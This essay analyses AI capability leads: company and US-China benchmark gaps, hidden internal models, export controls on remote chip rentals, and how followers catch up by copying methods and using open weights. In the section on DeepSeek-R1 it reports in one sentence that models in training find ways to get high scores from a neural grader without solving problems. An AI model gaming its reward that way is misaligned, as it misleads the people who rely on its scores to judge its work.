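Part of Anthropic's recent gains may come from catching up with other companies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased Anthropic models. According to Globaia's summary, the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's own version of the ECI rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year since, or 1.9 times the earlier pace. When METR added other companies' models, the ratio fell to 1.4.

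METR sees two possible reasons, and both may be true. Anthropic may have been behind the frontier in 2025, in which case its steeper line partly reflects catching up. Or other companies may have tuned their earlier models more closely to the benchmarks, which would make 1.4 too low. The first explanation fits the gaps in the table above, where Anthropic never quite reached the trend line.

A higher score also doesn't necessarily mean that the leader can do much that its rivals can't. Hong tested Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

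### Leads that outsiders cannot see

These are all release dates, but a company can use a model internally before anyone outside can test it. The date internal use begins matters more for winner-takes-all arguments, because the model can help with AI research from then on.

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, according to its system card for the model, and released it about seven months later. If Anthropic had released Claude 3 Opus the moment it was ready, OpenAI's real lead would have been nearly 19 months, not the 352 days in Epoch AI's record. But Anthropic presumably held its model back for a while as well, and that time has to come off again:

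internal lead = public lead + leader's delay before release − follower's delay before release

If both companies wait equally long to release their models, the public lead is correct, even though each has something better in private. Outsiders rarely know these delays. When a company says how long outside testers had a model before release, the delay was at least that long. miclchen collected the published testing times in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, but many companies disclose none, so these figures may not be typical.

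OpenAI's five-point lead in April 2026 shows how misleading the public ranking can be. Anthropic's staff had been using a version of Mythos Preview since February 24, six weeks before its restricted launch. scaling01 estimated that the model was about as capable as GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI did not release until April 23. For those two months the best public models were OpenAI's, with scores of 156 to 158, but Anthropic probably had a better one internally. This helps explain how Anthropic closed a five-point gap in 47 days, since much of the gap had never existed between the companies' internal models. Anthropic was not necessarily two months ahead, because OpenAI's staff may have been using GPT-5.5 Pro for some of that time.

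Leading companies' unreleased models have sometimes performed about equally well. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an unreleased model had scored 35 out of 42 on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems, which met the gold-medal standard.

The delays for GPT-4 and Mythos Preview are not strictly comparable, because GPT-4's is measured from the end of training and Mythos Preview's from the start of internal use. A newly trained model may need months of further work before it is very useful. The fall from seven months to six weeks is therefore weak evidence that companies now release faster. Some models are never released. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model fell short in internal alignment tests. Public rankings don't include it, however capable it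 was.

Restricted models can still have effects outside the companies that build them. Partners in Anthropic's Glasswing project used Mythos Preview to find and fix software flaws before any public release. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that 21 notable organizations disclosed around 1,500 serious vulnerabilities in June 2026, more than three and a half times the pre-Mythos monthly record. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that AI found many of them.

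Even a released model may be stronger than its public score. Anthropic's safeguards on Fable 5 blocked some requests, and the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead on roughly 8% of tasks in Artificial Analysis's tests, as DeepLearning.AI reported in *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. Outsiders could not independently test Mythos 5 because Anthropic had not released it publicly.

METR's work inside Anthropic is the closest anyone outside an AI company has come to measuring its internal progress. METR estimated a higher acceleration than Anthropic had published, mainly because it included newer, unreleased models. This is direct evidence that the company was moving faster than its public models indicated. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publication could help rival developers move faster, and any company with a lead worth protecting has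 a similar reason to keep the size of that lead secret.

The information also arrives late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, assessed the models Anthropic had on July 15. METR thought it plausible that those models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. These findings were almost four months out of date when they were published, which is longer than most companies have held first place. The review also covered only one company, and measuring an internal lead would require running the same tests on the unreleased models of at least two companies at about the same time.

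## How long the United States has led China

Aschenbrenner and Amodei think the lead that matters is the United States' lead over China, which has been much steadier than any company's lead. By Epoch AI's count, American developers have made every frontier model since 2023.

How far behind China started is less clear. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) quotes Zhang Yaqin, founding dean of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research, who thinks China was two to three years behind before the Chinese company DeepSeek emerged and has been two to three months behind since. The German broadcaster DW puts the initial gap at up to five years. Epoch AI's longest lag since 2023 is 14 months, much shorter than Zhang's estimate for the period before DeepSeek, while its average of seven months is well above his estimate for the period since.

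### A lag that rises and falls

The lag has varied widely around its seven-month average. In July 2025 Alibaba released a version of its Qwen3 model that scored 145.3 on the ECI, according to data Epoch AI published that December. That score falls between those of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from March (144.0) and OpenAI's o3 from April (146.8), so China was three to four months behind. The next leading Chinese models, Qwen3-Max, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek-V3.2, scored within a point of the July model. But American companies reached 150 with GPT-5 in August and 154 with Gemini 3 Pro in November. By the end of the year the lag had grown to about nine months.

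China seemed to have nearly caught up in July 2025, but by December it seemed to be falling further behind. A year after that July, Kimi K3 again made the gap seem close to closing. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* quotes Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, who wrote that the model had overturned the "conventional wisdom" of a six- to eight-month lag. Shen (2026), in *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, reported that analysts thought the gap could shrink to weeks. On the ECI, Kimi K3 was about five months behind, a shorter lag than average but not an unprecedented one.

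### Whether China has ever been in front

Stanford HAI writes that American and Chinese models have traded first place. This seems to contradict Epoch AI, mostly because the two measure different things. Stanford HAI compares models by votes on Arena, while Epoch AI combines many tests, including some far too hard for a typical voter to judge. In January 2025, for example, DeepSeek's R1 was about three ECI points behind OpenAI's o1, a gap that may not show up in votes on everyday questions.

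Chinese models have also come first on narrower rankings, which a country can do without ever having had the best model overall. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai, reached the top of a global ranking for agentic coding, in which a model works through a programming job by itself.

Epoch AI's claim is also based on best estimates. Its 90% interval for Qwen3-Max ran from 139.8 to 153.2, and GPT-5, released about a month earlier, scored 150, so Epoch AI can't rule out that a Chinese model was briefly level. But for China to have been ahead for long, Epoch AI would have to have repeatedly underrated Chinese models or overrated American ones.

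### What the US government's tests found

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests AI models for the US government. It published its first evaluation of Chinese models in September 2025. DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. CAISI has since tested each new leading Chinese model.

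| Chinese model | Month tested or reported | Comparison with American models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | Below GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 on agentic cyber and software tasks | Not given |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | Similar to GPT-5 | 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Similar to GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| GLM-5.2, cyber only | July 2026 | Similar to Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
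| Kimi K3, cyber only | July 2026 | Well below the leaders | Not given |

CAISI described Kimi K2 Thinking as the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, but it did worse on all three agentic benchmarks than Opus 4, which was more than five months older. Kimi was competitive in mathematics, scoring 93% on problems from a Stanford contest, compared with 92% for GPT-5.

To turn results like these into a lag, CAISI (2026) fits a simpler version of the formula behind the ECI, in which every task has the same slope. It then rescales the capabilities so that a 400-point advantage multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5, the best American model in the comparison, scored 1,260. That 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time.

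DeepSeek's own results suggest a much smaller gap. On the benchmarks it chose to publish, V4 Pro was about as good as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, then roughly two months old. CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw any results, and two of them use tasks that aren't public. One is PortBench, CAISI's own test, in which a model rewrites a command-line program in another programming language. The other is a restricted set of abstract puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation.

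| Benchmark | Tasks public? | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench (software) | No | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | No | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | Yes | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | Yes | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| FrontierScience | Yes | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Yes | 96% | 91% | 90% |
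| Three mathematics contests | Yes | 96–100% | 92–95% | 96–97% |

The PortBench tasks are secret, so outsiders can't check whether they are fair or scored correctly. They have to take the word of an agency whose parent department also writes the export controls on China. But the secrecy is what makes the test useful, because developers can't train on tasks they can't see.

Both points are sound, but the unpublished tests matter less here than one would expect from the argument about them. GPT-5.5's lead is larger on the public hacking benchmark (39 percentage points) than on either unpublished test. On most of the other public tests, top scores are close to the maximum, and when the best model scores 96% or more, a good follower's score can't be much lower.

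PortBench and SWE-Bench Verified both test software engineering, but only PortBench is secret. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 74% on SWE-Bench Verified and 44% on PortBench, while OpenAI's small GPT-5.4 mini scored 73% and 41%. If DeepSeek had trained for the public test much more than OpenAI had, V4 Pro's score should have fallen further than GPT-5.4 mini's. Instead, both fell by about 30 points, because weaker models do much worse on harder work.

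CAISI did try to be fair. It ran V4 Pro on its own servers with the settings DeepSeek recommends, and it reproduced DeepSeek's published GPQA score to check its setup. It also found that V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of the seven benchmarks where it compared costs.

The apparent improvement from eight months to six is less well supported. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), GLM-5.2 was within about two percentage points of DeepSeek V4 Pro on every shared benchmark except the hacking one, where it scored 39% to V4 Pro's 32%. It was slightly worse on PortBench. The two lags also come from different sets of tests, because CAISI left the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, on which V4 Pro had done badly, out of the later comparison. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker on PortBench than the older Opus 4.6.

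CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), tested Kimi K3 together, and only on cyber skills. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best American models reached between steps 28 and 29. In a separate test of 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in Chrome, the best American models took full control on about 20 and Kimi K3 on none.

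These results don't give a lag in months, and a model that fails at the last stage of an attack may be only slightly weaker than one that succeeds. The British institute estimates that open-weight models in general are four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, compared with six to ten at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

### How compute holds the lead open

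American companies' clearest advantage is compute. A developer with more chips can train larger models, try more ideas before committing to one, and still have enough chips to serve customers. Epoch AI's December 2025 data include estimates of the computation used to train some models, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic.

| Model | Country | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI |
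|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | United States | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 141.6 |
| Grok 4 | United States | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10<sup>26</sup> (speculative) | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 | United States | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> (speculative) | 150.0 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | China | July 2025 | 4.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 145.3 |
| Qwen3-Max | China | September 2025 | 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> (speculative) | 145.3 |
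| Kimi K2 Thinking | China | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 145.1 |

By these figures, GPT-5 used about 16 times as much training compute as Kimi K2 Thinking, and Grok 4 used more than 30 times as much as Qwen3-Max, the largest Chinese run in the table. The comparison is rough because countries also use their chips to run experiments and finished models, which the figures for final training runs exclude.

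The table also shows that a follower can catch up with much less compute. Qwen3-235B Thinking came out five months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet and scored higher, with about a seventh of the training compute. If the compute needed to reach a given level halved every six months, a developer with a seventh of the compute would expect to wait about 17 months. Chinese companies have been catching up faster than that, partly by learning from the leader and partly by using compute more efficiently. For example, OpenAI's open-weight model from August 2025, gpt-oss-120b, used about as much compute as the Qwen model but scored more than five points lower.

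Compute therefore seems to matter more for reaching a capability first than for catching up. It may come to matter more for followers too, because their models are growing. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), about 12 times as many as Qwen3-235B.

### Export controls and rented chips

The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, before Epoch AI's record of the lag begins, so the record includes no period without controls for comparison. The lag was longest early on, over GPT-4, and shorter afterwards even as Washington tightened the rules, so the controls didn't stop Chinese companies from catching up. But the controls may have made the lag longer than it would otherwise have been.

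Export policy has also both tightened and loosened. The Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing system, the AI Diffusion Rule, in January 2025. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, then opened the way to some sales to China, case by case, in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The Federal Register text requires exporters to certify that the chips fall below a performance limit and that the sale won't delay orders from American customers.

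Those rules concerned chips that cross a border, but a Chinese company could also rent chips in a data center abroad, such as in Malaysia, and use them over the internet. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) links to one reported case, in which the company Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips in Johor, Malaysia, for Alibaba.

A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 is meant to close this route. BIS (2026) describes its purpose as stopping companies from getting around existing restrictions through remote computing in third countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, sets out how it works:

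- Anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips needs a license if they know that a data center will use them to provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China.
- Compute counts as significant above 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. Data centers that work as a single networked unit count together.
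- Data centers that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license or face future export restrictions.
- Exports of these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need a license too, except for qualifying American companies.

Nvidia's H100 chip rates at about 15,800 units, so the threshold equals roughly 760 of them. If each chip managed 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second, about 40% of its top speed for ordinary training, 760 chips would need a little over five months to train Kimi K2 Thinking and about seven years to train GPT-5. The rule leaves Chinese companies room to rent chips for experiments and smaller models, but makes a frontier-sized training run abroad very hard without a license.

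How well it works will depend on enforcement. The license requirement applies only when the exporter knows what the chips are for, and an owner can hide behind subsidiaries. Morrison Foerster also calls some of BIS's claims about the legality of earlier rentals contestable. Still, the market shows early signs of reacting. The Business Times reports that Asian data centers are approaching American clients to replace Chinese demand. It also reports that the hourly price of renting Nvidia's B300 chip has fallen 7% since the end of October, although rental prices can fall for other reasons.

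### What a slower release schedule would do

Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases. People familiar with the matter told The Business Times that the company expects the gap to grow to a year or longer if it loses all its overseas compute. Z.ai's next flagship model is already late, partly because American companies have become better at blocking distillation.

A longer interval between releases raises the lag even if each new model is as close to the frontier as the last. Suppose Moonshot's models always arrive five months behind the frontier. If it releases one every six months, its lag grows from five months to 11 before the next model resets it, and averages eight. If it releases one every 12 months, its lag grows to 17 months and averages 11.

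China's overall lag would grow by less, because DeepSeek, Alibaba and others also release models in between. These companies may depend on rented chips to different degrees. The forecast also comes from anonymous sources and assumes a complete cutoff, which the rule doesn't impose. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) gives a milder forecast of a lag of up to nine months. A nine-month lag would be longer than the average since 2023 but about the same as at the end of 2025.

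### Whether the gap is closing

The strongest evidence that the gap is closing comes from Bloomberg Intelligence. It put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at an average of 10% to 15% over the year before June 2026, then 9% in May, 6% in June and about 3% after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September. *最新报告：美国对华AI领先优势降至3%，历史最低* (2026), an article from the Chinese news site 观察者网, gives the scores behind the 3% figure. On LiveBench, a general test of language models, DeepSeek's model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best scored 83.4.

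LiveBench scores have a real zero, so this percentage means more than Stanford HAI's 2.7% on Arena, but it still understates the difference. DeepSeek's model lost 18.9 points out of 100 and Anthropic's lost 16.6, so DeepSeek's lost 14% more points even though its score was only 3% lower. Percentage gaps in scores also tend to shrink as both models approach full marks, even if the follower is still just as many months behind. Robert Lea, the Bloomberg Intelligence analyst who wrote the report, warned that such rankings change.

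Measured in months, the gap looks roughly steady. Since the middle of 2025 it has ranged from three or four months to about nine, with no trend clearly distinguishable from the effects of release timing and choice of tests. The British estimate of the gap in cyber skills has shrunk, but by only two or three months in about a year and a half.

The gap in capability points has probably widened. When Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, it was about five ECI points behind GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 then raised the frontier to 174 in November. To stay within five points, a Chinese model would have had to reach 169, a gain of almost 12 points in under four months. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) suggests that Moonshot's latest model hasn't done so. The model matched the level of a closed American model within 93 days on one index,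 but it was 11 to 12 points behind the best closed models on Artificial Analysis' index.

Those two results are compatible because the 93-day gap is backward-looking, and the newest American models can still be far ahead. The forecasts scaling01 made for Kimi K3 in July imply that Chinese models gain about nine points a year, and Moonshot's about 12. At those rates, Chinese models starting from Kimi K3's score would reach 174 between late 2027 and mid-2028, roughly 12 to 20 months after Fable 5.2. This forecast is pessimistic for China because it assumes that Chinese progress stays at its old pace while American progress speeds up, even though Chinese companies have usually been quick to adopt whatever made American models better.

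## How followers catch up: copied methods, cheaper training and open-weight releases

A leading developer spends much of its money searching for a method that works, and a follower can skip most of that search. Suppose there are five plausible ways to build a better model, each costs $100 million to try, and only one works. A company that tries them in random order until it finds the right one will need three attempts on average, which cost $300 million. A rival that knows which one worked spends $100 million and also saves the time the leader spent on the failures.

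Followers can learn from a release in several ways. It shows that a capability is achievable, which makes spending money on it much easier to justify. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists this "proof-of-concept effect" among the reasons followers move quickly. Customers can then test the product, time its answers and look for its weaknesses, and the developer usually publishes some explanation of how it works.

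Researchers also change employers and take what they know with them. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), a study by the research firm SemiAnalysis, mentions an exodus from Meta's AI laboratory to the French company Mistral, whose Mixtral model was an early open-weight step toward GPT-4's level. Hires and publications can also hint at a company's plans before it releases a product. Before OpenAI released its reasoning models, it published a paper on rewarding individual steps of reasoning and recruited Noam Brown, known for his poker-playing AI. By mid-2024, according to SemiAnalysis, every major laboratory was publishing research on giving models more time to think.

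### How DeepSeek followed o1

OpenAI released the first of those models, o1-preview, on September 12, 2024. Its announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), reported results on the AIME, a contest for strong US high-school math students. GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems, while the full o1, released that December, solved 74%.

OpenAI disclosed its general method but not the details. It had used reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards a model for good results instead of giving it examples to imitate. Accuracy kept rising with more of this training and with more time spent on each problem. Rivals therefore knew which technique to use and that more of it would probably improve results. OpenAI showed users only a summary of the model's raw reasoning, citing competitive advantage as one reason.

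DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025, 130 days after o1-preview. It started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a general model it had released in December, and Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, describe how they turned it into a reasoning model. The central loop is simple:

1. Give the model a problem whose answer a computer can check, such as a mathematics question with a numerical answer.
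2. Have the model write 16 answers, each with its reasoning.
3. Reward the correct answers, with a further reward for laying out the reasoning in the required format.
4. Compare each answer's reward with the average for its group, and adjust the model so that better-than-average answers become more likely.

In the fourth step, DeepSeek subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If four of the 16 answers are correct and only correctness counts, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct answer then gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all 16 answers are right, or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from the problem, so the developer needs problems that the model solves only some of the time.

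*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a longer version of the same paper, gives the settings in enough detail for others to try the method. DeepSeek trained the first version, R1-Zero, for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and about 16 answers per question, or about 5.3 million answers in total. The model's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, although DeepSeek had given it no worked examples of reasoning. Its answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek fixed most of that with a few thousand example conversations and further rounds of training, and the finished R1 scored 79.8%.

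DeepSeek had published R1's reinforcement-learning method in early 2024, months before o1 came out, so R1 was not simply a copy of o1. The method was a variant of one that OpenAI researchers had published in 2017, and it needed less compute. DeepSeek might have built a reasoning model without o1, though perhaps later. It may also have trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models, which is called distillation and differs from using a published idea. o1 clearly added evidence that using reinforcement learning to train reasoning models deserved a lot of compute.

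R1 also didn't fully match o1. It beat the full o1's published score on the AIME, but on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it scored 71.5% to o1's 77.3%. It couldn't use tools such as search engines or calculators. SemiAnalysis claims that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. That is surely an exaggeration, but it is fair to warn that a good benchmark result isn't the same as a finished product.

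DeepSeek could turn V3 into R1 with little extra compute only because it already had V3. Epoch AI estimates that V3 took 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train and that the May 2025 version of R1 took 4.0 × 10<sup>24</sup> in total, so the reasoning training added about a fifth. Guo and colleagues conclude that the base model already had much of the potential for reasoning, and that bringing it out took hard questions, a reliable way to check answers and enough compute. A company with a weak base model could have gained much less from the same paper.

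By publishing its recipe, DeepSeek gave other developers more information than it had received from OpenAI's announcement. The paper also explains that DeepSeek avoided using a neural network to grade answers to the reasoning problems, because a model in training tends to find ways to get high scores from such a grader without solving the problem. Both OpenAI and other followers could use this warning to skip that experiment.

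### How fast the required compute falls

A follower that starts later can also train more cheaply, because everyone's methods improve. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls between threefold and 60-fold a year. The difference matters a great deal to a developer with fewer chips. If the leader used R times as much compute as the follower can afford, and the requirement falls r-fold each year, the follower has to wait

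12 × ln(R) / ln(r) months.

For a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute, that gives:

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Wait |
|---|---|
| 3-fold | 25 months |
| 16-fold | 10 months |
| 60-fold | 7 months |

The lowest figure comes from data for 2012 to 2023 and covers only pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training. The two higher figures come from the LessWrong post, which covers 2023 to 2025 and estimates how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model falls. For each level of capability, its author fitted a line through the models that had reached that level with less training compute than any earlier model. The median decline in compute was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average gave nearly 60-fold.

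Those results are shaky. The estimates for individual capability levels ranged from twofold to about 30,000-fold a year, and each trend line rested on eight models at most. One commenter suspected that the result was driven by Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, which were trained with enormous amounts of compute. When the author removed both, the average fell to 44-fold but the median stayed at 16-fold. Later models may also be better tuned to the tests, and reasoning models shift some of the compute from training to running the model. The author's overall guess for the following year was 20-fold, with an 80% interval from twofold to 200-fold.

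Comparing a later model with GPT-4 gives a cruder check. Fifteen months after GPT-4's release, Alibaba's Qwen2-72B roughly matched it with about a seventh of the training compute, on Epoch AI's estimates. That is a nearly fivefold reduction in compute per year, toward the bottom of the range, although some other model may have matched GPT-4 with even less.

Small followers may gain less from better methods than these averages suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of its estimated efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes: the switch from an older type of neural network to the transformer, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. Both save a larger share of computing power in larger training runs. If that is right, part of what looks like steady progress in methods comes from bigger budgets, and developers that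 stay small don't get that part.

### What the 13-fold price fall measures

The best-known figure for falling costs is for running models, not training them. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, summarize Epoch AI's work on the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. That price fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a model in OpenAI's o3 series could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

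Prices fall fastest for the newest capabilities. Just after a model first reaches a score, the price of matching it falls at a rate of 75-fold a year, but two years later the rate is only 4.7-fold. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a level can charge extra for it until competitors arrive. If so, the early fall comes partly from shrinking profit margins, and the cost of the computation has fallen less than the price. The rate also depends heavily on the test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates of 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems and only about threefold on the AIME.

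A price fall like this means that the leader can't charge a premium for any single capability for long. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that can run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less. If a company stopped improving, its customers would soon be getting the same results on their own computers.

The economist Alex Tabarrok argues in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (2026) that open models threaten the leaders less than they seem to, because the leaders' models also cost less each year for the same performance. The GPQA example supports him, since both the expensive model and the cheap one came from OpenAI. A follower that undercuts last year's frontier model on price may still have to compete with the leader's own budget version of it.

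### Why a lead can last without growing

If following is so much easier than leading, one might expect followers to draw level and stay there. They mostly haven't. A simple equation in Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, shows why. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, divides a follower's progress into its own research and what it picks up from the leader. With v for the leader's speed, a for the follower's own research, G for the gap between them and d for the rate of diffusion, the gap changes at

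v − a − dG.

The last term matters most. A follower far behind has a lot to copy and moves quickly, while one close behind has little left to copy and must rely on its own research. The gap stops changing when the three terms cancel out:

steady gap = (v − a) / d

If the gap is larger than this, copying outpaces the leader and the gap shrinks. If it is smaller, the leader pulls away.

Now suppose the leader stops, so that v is zero. The gap then shrinks at a + dG, and from a starting gap of G<sub>0</sub> it follows

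G(t) = (G<sub>0</sub> + a/d) e<sup>−dt</sup> − a/d.

The follower has caught up when this reaches zero, which happens when e<sup>dt</sup> = 1 + dG<sub>0</sub>/a. Taking logarithms gives

catch-up time = (1/d) × ln(1 + dG<sub>0</sub>/a).

Suppose the leader gains 14 ECI points a year, the frontier's recent pace on Epoch AI's figures. Suppose also, using invented numbers, that the follower's own research adds 8 points a year and that copying adds one point a year for every point of the gap (d = 1). The steady gap is then (14 − 8) / 1 = 6 points. At that gap both sides advance at 14 points a year, so the follower stays 6/14 of a year, or about five months, behind. If the leader stopped, the follower would need ln(1 + 6/8) = 0.56 years, or about 6.7 months, to catch up.

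The leader in this example does better research every year and never gets further ahead. The follower copies continuously and never catches up. A steady lag, like the one between the United States and China, is therefore weak evidence about how good the follower would be by itself. All three followers below trail the same leader by six points and about five months:

| Own research (points a year) | Diffusion rate (d) | Share of progress from copying | Catch-up time if the leader stops |
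|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.5 | 21% | 5.8 months |
| 8 | 1 | 43% | 6.7 months |
| 2 | 2 | 86% | 11.7 months |

The more a follower depends on copying, the longer it takes to close the last part of the gap. If it did no research of its own, it would keep getting closer to a leader that had stopped improving but never fully catch up.

Gan's numbers resemble the bottom row. In his main scenario, the follower starts six months behind, needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped, and gets 81% of its initial progress from diffusion. But he took the first two figures from the AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed scenarios of AI development, and calculated the third from them, so nobody has measured that share. In a simpler version of his calculation that keeps the 12-month catch-up time, the share is 94% if the follower starts four months behind and 58% if it starts eight months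 behind.

The equation also fits the odd recent pattern in which the gap between countries grew more in points than in months. If the leader in the example speeds up from 14 points a year to 20, the steady gap doubles from six points to 12, but the lag rises only from about five months to seven. The gap also widens gradually, taking about eight months to get halfway to its new level when d equals 1.

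Real diffusion is much less smooth. It comes in bursts when companies release models, and a leader can slow it down by keeping its best model private. Knowledge also flows in both directions, since OpenAI's staff can read DeepSeek's papers, but Gan assumes it flows only from the leader to the follower. In his full model, research can speed up as AI improves, which the equation above leaves out.

### What a weight release hands over

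The most complete way for a developer to share a model's capabilities is to publish its weights. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model without the developer's permission, even if the developer later changes its mind. They can train it further on their own data, remove its safeguards or use it as the base for a better model. For example, DeepSeek also published the weights of DeepSeek-V3-Base, so another company could have applied the R1 method to them without paying for the four-fifths of the compute that went into the base model.

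A developer that downloads a model's weights doesn't get the training data, the software that coordinates thousands of chips or the engineers' knowledge of what went wrong. It can improve the model it has, but to build a much stronger one it would have to assemble its own training pipeline and pay for a large training run.

Running the model also takes a lot of hardware. R1 has 671 billion parameters, about 37 billion of which are active at a time, according to *A comparative benchmark of DeepSeek-R1 on the USMLE*, a study of its answers to medical-licensing questions. At one byte per parameter, the weights alone take up 671 gigabytes, more than the 640 gigabytes of memory in a server with eight Nvidia H100 chips. Kimi K3 is about four times the size of R1.

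Most users instead pay a company to run open models for them. SemiAnalysis reports that Fireworks, one such company, processes more than 40 trillion tokens (word fragments) a day, twice the volume OpenAI's developer service handled at the end of March 2026. Open weights therefore make a model very widely available, but somebody still has to own the chips that run it, and a country short of chips can run fewer copies.

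### How far open-weight models trail

Epoch AI's estimate of the average open-weight lag rose from three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026. However, the first estimate averages over levels of capability and the second over days, and four months is well inside the first estimate's 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The rise is therefore not good evidence that open models are falling further behind, though the estimates don't show the gap closing either.

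The gap between open-weight and closed models closed once, in July 2024, when Meta released Llama 3.1-405B. Epoch AI rated it level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then the best closed model. The tie lasted seven weeks, until OpenAI released its first reasoning models. But Epoch AI estimates that Meta used about 40% more training compute than Anthropic had used for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released a month earlier.

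### Whether catch-up time halves each era

SemiAnalysis concludes that in each new era of AI, open models take half as long to catch up as they did in the one before. It divides recent history into three eras and uses different benchmarks for each, because a test that separates the models of 2023 is too easy for those of 2026. An era begins when a leading company pulls ahead with a breakthrough. Rivals then work out what it did and close the gap.

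| Era | Closed model | Open model that matched it | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1-405B | About 17 |
| Reasoning | o1-preview | R1, May 2025 version | 8.5 |
| Agents | Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 | 4.8 |
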